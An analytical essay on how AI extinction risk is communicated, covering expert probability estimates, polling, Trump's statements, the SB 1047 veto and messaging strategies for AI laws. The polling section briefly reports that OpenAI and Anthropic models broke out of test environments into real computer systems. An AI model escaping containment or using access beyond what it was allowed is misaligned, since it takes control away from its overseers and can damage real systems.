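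No such record exists for human extinction. Hubinger's figure is his own degree of belief after years of studying the problem, as he made fairly clear by writing "I personally think". Researchers who often exchange such guesses would recognise the figure as rough, so for them it is an open simplification. Someone used to hearing that a vaccine causes serious side effects in 2 people out of 10,000 may assume that somebody has calculated the risk of extinction in a similar way. Axios says that people outside the companies hear such a number as a safety alarm, and compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. This is a journalist's impression, and nobody seems to have surveyed how people understood the figure.

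Putting several guesses together can make them look like repeated measurements of the same thing. These are the ones that Axios reports.

| Who | Estimate | What might happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | Not stated |
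| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |

A disaster that leaves most people alive could fit Amodei's description but not Hubinger's, so the similar figures don't necessarily show agreement. The list also consists of people known for worrying about AI, so it can't show what researchers in general think.

A single number also hides why someone chose it. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 75% chance that alignment will prove fairly easy, leaving a 1% risk of extinction, and a 25% chance that it will prove very hard, leaving a 40% risk. Her overall estimate is

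0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 40% = 10.75%.

A colleague who is confident that the risk is close to 11% would give the same answer but expect to learn much less from research into how hard the problem is. The first researcher has a strong reason to do that research, because the result would move her estimate to 1% or 40%.

Regulators would hardly let an aircraft fly if its maker couldn't say whether the risk of a crash was 1% or 40%, so the comparison with Boeing holds even though nobody has measured the risk from AI. But the lack of measurement does affect how far a listener should adopt the speaker's number. A measured crash rate gives everyone the same reason to worry, whereas a listener should weigh one expert's guess against other people's. A listener who gave Hubinger's 10% one-third of the weight, and a sceptic's 0.1% the rest, would arrive at about 3.4%, which is still a frightening chance of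 extinction but about a third of the figure in the headlines.

Hubinger could have avoided most of the confusion with a few more words: "Nobody can measure this risk. My own guess is above 10% within ten years, and other researchers' guesses differ widely." In the experiments on vaccines and unemployment figures, speakers who admitted uncertainty usually lost little trust if they still gave a number. The longer version would probably have spread less widely than the original, though the original spread mostly because of who wrote it.

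### Whether extinction warnings serve the industry

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems, makes a broader charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies draw attention to future catastrophes and away from the discrimination, false information and faked videos that AI already causes. He considers this a better method than the one American tobacco executives agreed on in 1953, which was to answer evidence about smoking by calling for more research. Warnings about catastrophe also imply that only the companies can control what they have built.

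He bases this mainly on the order of events. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules they had designed. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He doesn't claim to have evidence of a secret plan, and thinks it more likely that executives saw the idea working and kept using it.

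Part of this charge can be tested, because if extinction warnings distract people from present harms, those who read them should become less concerned about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. In every case, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

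That is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry that one danger can use up. It doesn't fully answer Kayser-Bril, who is mainly concerned with politicians. A minister may care about both kinds of risk but have time for only one bill, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The participants also read just a few headlines on one occasion, well before extinction dominated the news for weeks.

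Supporters of the warnings can also reply that the strategy would be strange. Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors, presumably because frightened people don't want one nearby. A company that calls its own product a threat to humanity invites the kind of ban that Sanders proposes. This reply works better for Hubinger and Coxon than for executives who, like those of 2023, call for restraint and then carry on. Amodei would argue that a company that stops alone only lets less careful rivals overtake it. That may be true, but someone who wanted to continue would make the same argument.

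### Polls before and after September

Americans were already wary of AI before Coxon resigned. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), the economist Max Roser compared five surveys of randomly chosen participants. All five found more negative views than positive ones. The table combines some of these surveys with other polls from September.

| Pollster | When it asked people | Result |
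|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Pew | June 2026 | 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 38% were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
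| Ipsos | October 2026 | 17% thought AI extremely bad for society, 2% extremely good |

A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. They wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

Each row of the table comes from a different question, so the table doesn't show that alarm has grown. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI because of their job, and have no opinion about its speed. Pew published its results on 16 September, eight days after Coxon's post, but had collected them in June, so they can't reflect any reaction to him.

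Even if pollsters repeated a question, only a fairly large change in the answers would be distinguishable from sampling error. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. For the difference between two such polls, the margin is √2 × 2.9, or about 4 points. Anthropic's survey of expectations did repeat a question in September, but that question was about what AI would be able to do, not whether people feared it.

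Even a clear rise in concern would not show that the warnings had caused it. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Data centres had become an issue in the elections due that November, and people were worried about their jobs. Opinion had also been souring for years. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one when Pew first asked its question in 2021, and by more than five to one in June 2026. Some effect from the warnings is plausible, since people who read alarming articles in the experiment by Hou and colleagues came to think AI was worse for society. But to estimate the effect of Coxon's post, pollsters would have needed to question the same people before and after it, and to compare those who had seen it with similar people who hadn't.

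The polls also don't show whether people now judge the danger more accurately. Quinnipiac's September poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten humanity's survival. Roser takes the 73% in that poll as a majority who believe AI might do so, but people could sensibly answer "somewhat concerned" whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in five. Asking them to estimate the chance would tell us more, although most would be guessing. The fear-appeal research also suggests that alarm is of limited use to people who can't do much about the danger, and Coxon proposed a remedy for governments to carry out.

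### President Trump's change of tone

On 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). That was an oversimplification in the other direction. Hubinger's 10% may be far too high, but Hubinger and the colleagues who supported Coxon evidently meant what they wrote.

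Many of Trump's own voters disagreed with him about the pace of AI. In the AP-NORC poll later that month, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, and large majorities of both wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and that he resisted slowing it down for fear that China would gain an advantage.

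The president's language then softened. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But in a speech to foreign leaders on 19 November, he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

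He had stopped dismissing the danger, but he still opposed the binding rules that many of the people warning about it wanted. The warnings, the polls or the approaching elections may have contributed to his change in tone, but his public statements don't show which mattered most.

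## Softening the message to win support for AI laws

Jacob Coxon accused AI executives of voicing fears in private that they toned down for the press. Some campaigners for AI laws have also toned down their fears in public. They believe AI may become capable enough to kill everyone, but they talk to legislators about cyberattacks, biological weapons or jobs because they expect to sound more reasonable. Those risks are real, so the campaigners needn't say anything false. Critics reply that legislators misunderstand the danger as a result and write laws too weak to deal with it. Much of this argument is about SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

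### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have given developers of very large AI models duties at each stage. At first, it would have covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing, plus expensive modified versions of them.

| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
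| Before training | Guard the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan (with secrets blacked out) |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent it |
| Every year | Hire an outside auditor and send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance |
| Within 72 hours | Report any safety incident, such as the theft or escape of a model |

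Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punish employees who reported such a risk. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

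### How supporters described the danger

The bill's opening findings warned of "novel threats to public safety and security," such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Neither the findings nor the definition of critical harm mentioned human extinction, although an AI killing everyone would have met that definition.

Supporters mostly used similar language in public. Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what big AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Fortune (2024) said the bill targeted the use of AI for purposes such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, went a little further and wrote of "catastrophic harm" in the Santa Monica Daily Press' *California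 must not fall for tech industry's false choices on AI safety*. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener said after the veto that the companies' decisions affected "the future of the planet".

Some supporters thought of the bill in starker terms. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which tells their side using anonymous sources, says the bill was meant to reduce the risk of "existential catastrophes". In 2023 another co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, had organised a widely reported public statement about the risk of extinction, so a legislator who looked into the bill's backers could easily have found out what worried them.

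Other supporters had different reasons. The third co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, wanted the state to plan a public computing cluster for academics and others who couldn't afford their own. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA seemed mainly concerned about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. The bill's backers had no single motive to hide, so it would be unfair to call its wording a cover story.

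### Whether naming extinction would have helped

Nate Soares belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls advising friends who were drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose tougher rules. He says the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. This oversimplifies the bill by leaving out its shutdown requirement, audits and ban on releasing dangerous models. But even with those measures, the bill was mild for anyone who expects AI to kill everyone.

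Soares thinks this mildness made politicians suspicious. Senator Ted Cruz warned against "artificial roadblocks" in the race with China, and J.D. Vance said that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents". Soares concludes that they saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry to benefit its biggest firms, and didn't understand that anyone feared extinction. He asks why people who really believed everyone was going to die would propose annual reports.

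A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares admits that each of them could interpret the veto to fit what they already believed, so it didn't help settle the matter.

His newer evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The publicity team sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. The friend was surprised, but still isn't sure SB 1047 should have been bolder, because an approach that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023. Praising a book is also much easier than voting for a law. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public.

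Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't clearly support either side. Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". In 2024, such evidence would have been harder to provide for extinction than for cyberattacks, so a bill that was franker about extinction might have given him another reason to refuse.

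Astral Codex Ten doesn't believe Newsom's explanation. It points out that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would apply only to big companies, and suspects that wealthy technology investors with influence over Newsom decided the outcome. Astral Codex Ten was on the losing side, but other facts also suggest that wording was not the main problem. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%. The bill won over legislators and voters despite its soft message, and it is hard to say what message would have persuaded Newsom.

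Soares was also recommending two changes at once, a franker explanation and tougher rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mild law would remove 10% of the danger and has a 50% chance of passing, while a tough law would remove 60% but has only a 10% chance. The expected reductions are 5% and 6%, so the tough law is slightly better, even though it will probably not pass. Suppose instead that the campaigners keep the mild law and explain their fears more openly. If this lowers the chance of passing from 50% to 40%, the expected reduction falls from 5% to 4%. They would have to weigh that loss against any benefit to later debates, since even a defeated bill can change what politicians are willing to discuss.

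### Choosing what to stress, or misleading people

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued that people who hide their beliefs about AI in ways that predictably mislead others are lying. Their definition is broader than the traditional one, since some people who never say anything false would count as lying. Whether or not we call it lying, Leahy and Alfour are right to ask what listeners will believe.

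Imagine a campaigner who fears extinction most but is also sincerely worried about biological weapons. He meets a senator and might say any of these things:

| What he says | What the senator is likely to believe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and this bill requires companies to check for that." | AI poses this risk, and the bill addresses it | Honest emphasis |
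| "Biological weapons are what worry us most." | He has no greater fear | A lie |
| "We're focusing on biological weapons," when she asks what the worst outcome would be | Nothing worse is likely | Misleading, though true |
| "With these audits in place, companies can develop AI safely." | The bill solves the problem | A lie, if he thinks audits would barely reduce the main danger |

The first statement is no more deceptive than a doctor telling a smoker about heart disease without listing every other disease smoking causes. The last may do the most harm, because the senator could vote for the bill and consider the matter settled. She would have the "false sense of security" that worried Newsom, though for a different reason.

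One way to tell emphasis from deception is to ask whether the listener would change her decision if she knew the speaker's full view. Some actors who supported SB 1047 evidently would not have. Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill quoted in Astral Codex Ten, says some of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and supported the bill anyway. They had their own reasons for supporting it, so nobody needed to mislead them.

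In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares offers four arguments against hiding the fear of extinction: people are good at noticing dishonesty, frank conversations usually go better, laws aimed at other problems won't stop superintelligence, and there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar risks to unfamiliar ones. To support the second argument, he describes a dinner at which guests who were concerned about AI toned down their fears and brought up AI-assisted terrorism. An elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years. However, politicians who dine with Soares may be unusually open to the idea that AI could cause extinction.

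His third argument matters most for deciding what a law should contain. Testing whether models can help make biological weapons would not stop a company from building superintelligence, but some rules help with both dangers, such as SB 1047's requirement that companies be able to shut a model down. A campaigner can honestly promote rules of that kind by talking about weapons, but one who wants to ban superintelligence will eventually have to explain why.

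### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to talk about harms closer to people's lives. To find out which messages would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

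Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction, the kind of danger that SB 1047's supporters stressed, did moderately well. Inequality and mental health scored lower. Extinction came last and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

The method measures which messages people prefer, but not how well any of them works. Someone who found all four messages alarming still had to pick one as the least compelling. The study didn't count petitions signed or letters sent, and it had no control group that saw no messages. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can affect a whole theme's result. For example, a line about AI being "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality lowered the result for the mental health theme.

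Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that people respond to AI this way. The large meta-analysis found no type of fear appeal that reliably backfired, so it would be surprising if most people ignored all warnings about death.

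All four authors work in advocacy or related fields. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They share the fear of extinction and want laws that reduce the risk, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to do badly. But they were testing a strategy that fits their own work, and independent researchers might have chosen different messages. The survey also took place 11 months before Coxon's resignation made extinction a major news story.

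Their plan is to start with everyday worries and work towards broader laws. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They concede that such campaigns could stop at shallow measures such as age limits. For example, the time limits for children in California's Adam's Law would not stop an adult from using AI to build a weapon.

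Softening the message is honest as long as people know what they are supporting. A woman who signs a petition to protect jobs has no complaint if the campaigners also fear extinction, unless they use her signature to lobby for a ban on superintelligence that she has never heard of. They could avoid this by mentioning both aims. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms, so mentioning extinction need not weaken a campaign about jobs.

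### Who already supports regulation

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation at an average of 5.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). National averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

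Each person then compared nine pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

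People who saw AI as a risk were more likely to support regulation, as were those who knew more about it. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no clear difference. "Knowing more" meant answering three quiz questions correctly, one of which was to identify Anthropic as an AI company, so it is a poor measure of whether someone understands what AI can do. These links came from an exploratory analysis and don't show that changing someone's view of AI would change their support for regulation.

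The survey also suggests that a message that wins over the public may work less well on the people who write laws. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among respondents with high incomes, a high level of education and professional or managerial jobs than among respondents with none of these advantages.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Their statistical model gives these estimates for different groups:

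| Group | Share wanting legal requirements |
|---|---|
| Thought the planned EU rules were not strict enough | 93% |
| Thought the EU rules were too strict | 73% |
| Intended to vote for a left-wing party | 94% |
| Intended to vote for a right-wing party | 88% |
| Had recently seen or heard about AI in the media | 92% |
| Had not | 82% |

Fear that AI would become uncontrollable was strongly linked to people's views of the EU rules, but it accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in whether they wanted any rules. Nearly everyone wanted rules, so there was little variation to explain. The link with views of the EU rules is also unsurprising, because people who find existing proposals too strict will be less keen on regulation.

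These surveys suggest that campaigners rarely need to soften their message to persuade the public that AI needs rules. Making people care enough to act is harder. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Politicians can reject a popular bill if few voters will punish them for it, as the veto of SB 1047 suggests.

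### The experiment that matters most

The main gap in the evidence is how understating what AI can do affects people's support for AI laws. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposed rules, but not the description of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about different dangers, but didn't test whether any of them changed people's minds. Pauketat and colleagues came closer, but they described an imagined AI that could govern itself or feel, rather than giving understated or accurate accounts of what real systems can do.

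Understating what AI can do could either raise or lower support for AI laws. People who think AI is weak may see less danger and less need for laws. Or they may want strict rules because they don't want hospitals and courts to rely on a machine that keeps making mistakes. They might also support the wrong rules, such as a ban on AI in hospitals where it works well, while seeing no need to test whether it can help someone attack a power grid.

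Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. One would read that chatbots only remix text and can't do expert work. Another would read an accurate account of what AI can and can't do, and a third would read the same account plus the speaker's fear of extinction. The fourth would read nothing about AI. Everyone would then say whether they supported specific measures, such as outside audits, and could send a real message to their representative. A month later, all four groups would read about something AI had done that contradicted what the first group had read, and answer the same questions again. They would also say how much they trusted the original speaker.

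If 60% of one group supported audits and 65% of another did, researchers would need about 1,470 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Allowing for 30% to drop out before the second round, they would have to recruit about 8,400, far fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

Director's condition is that deception must work substantially better than honesty. The understated account would meet it only if it produced clearly more support than both accurate accounts and kept that support after people learned the truth. If support rose at first but later fell below the level among people who had read the accurate account, campaigners would have gained a few weeks of support for a law that might take years to pass.
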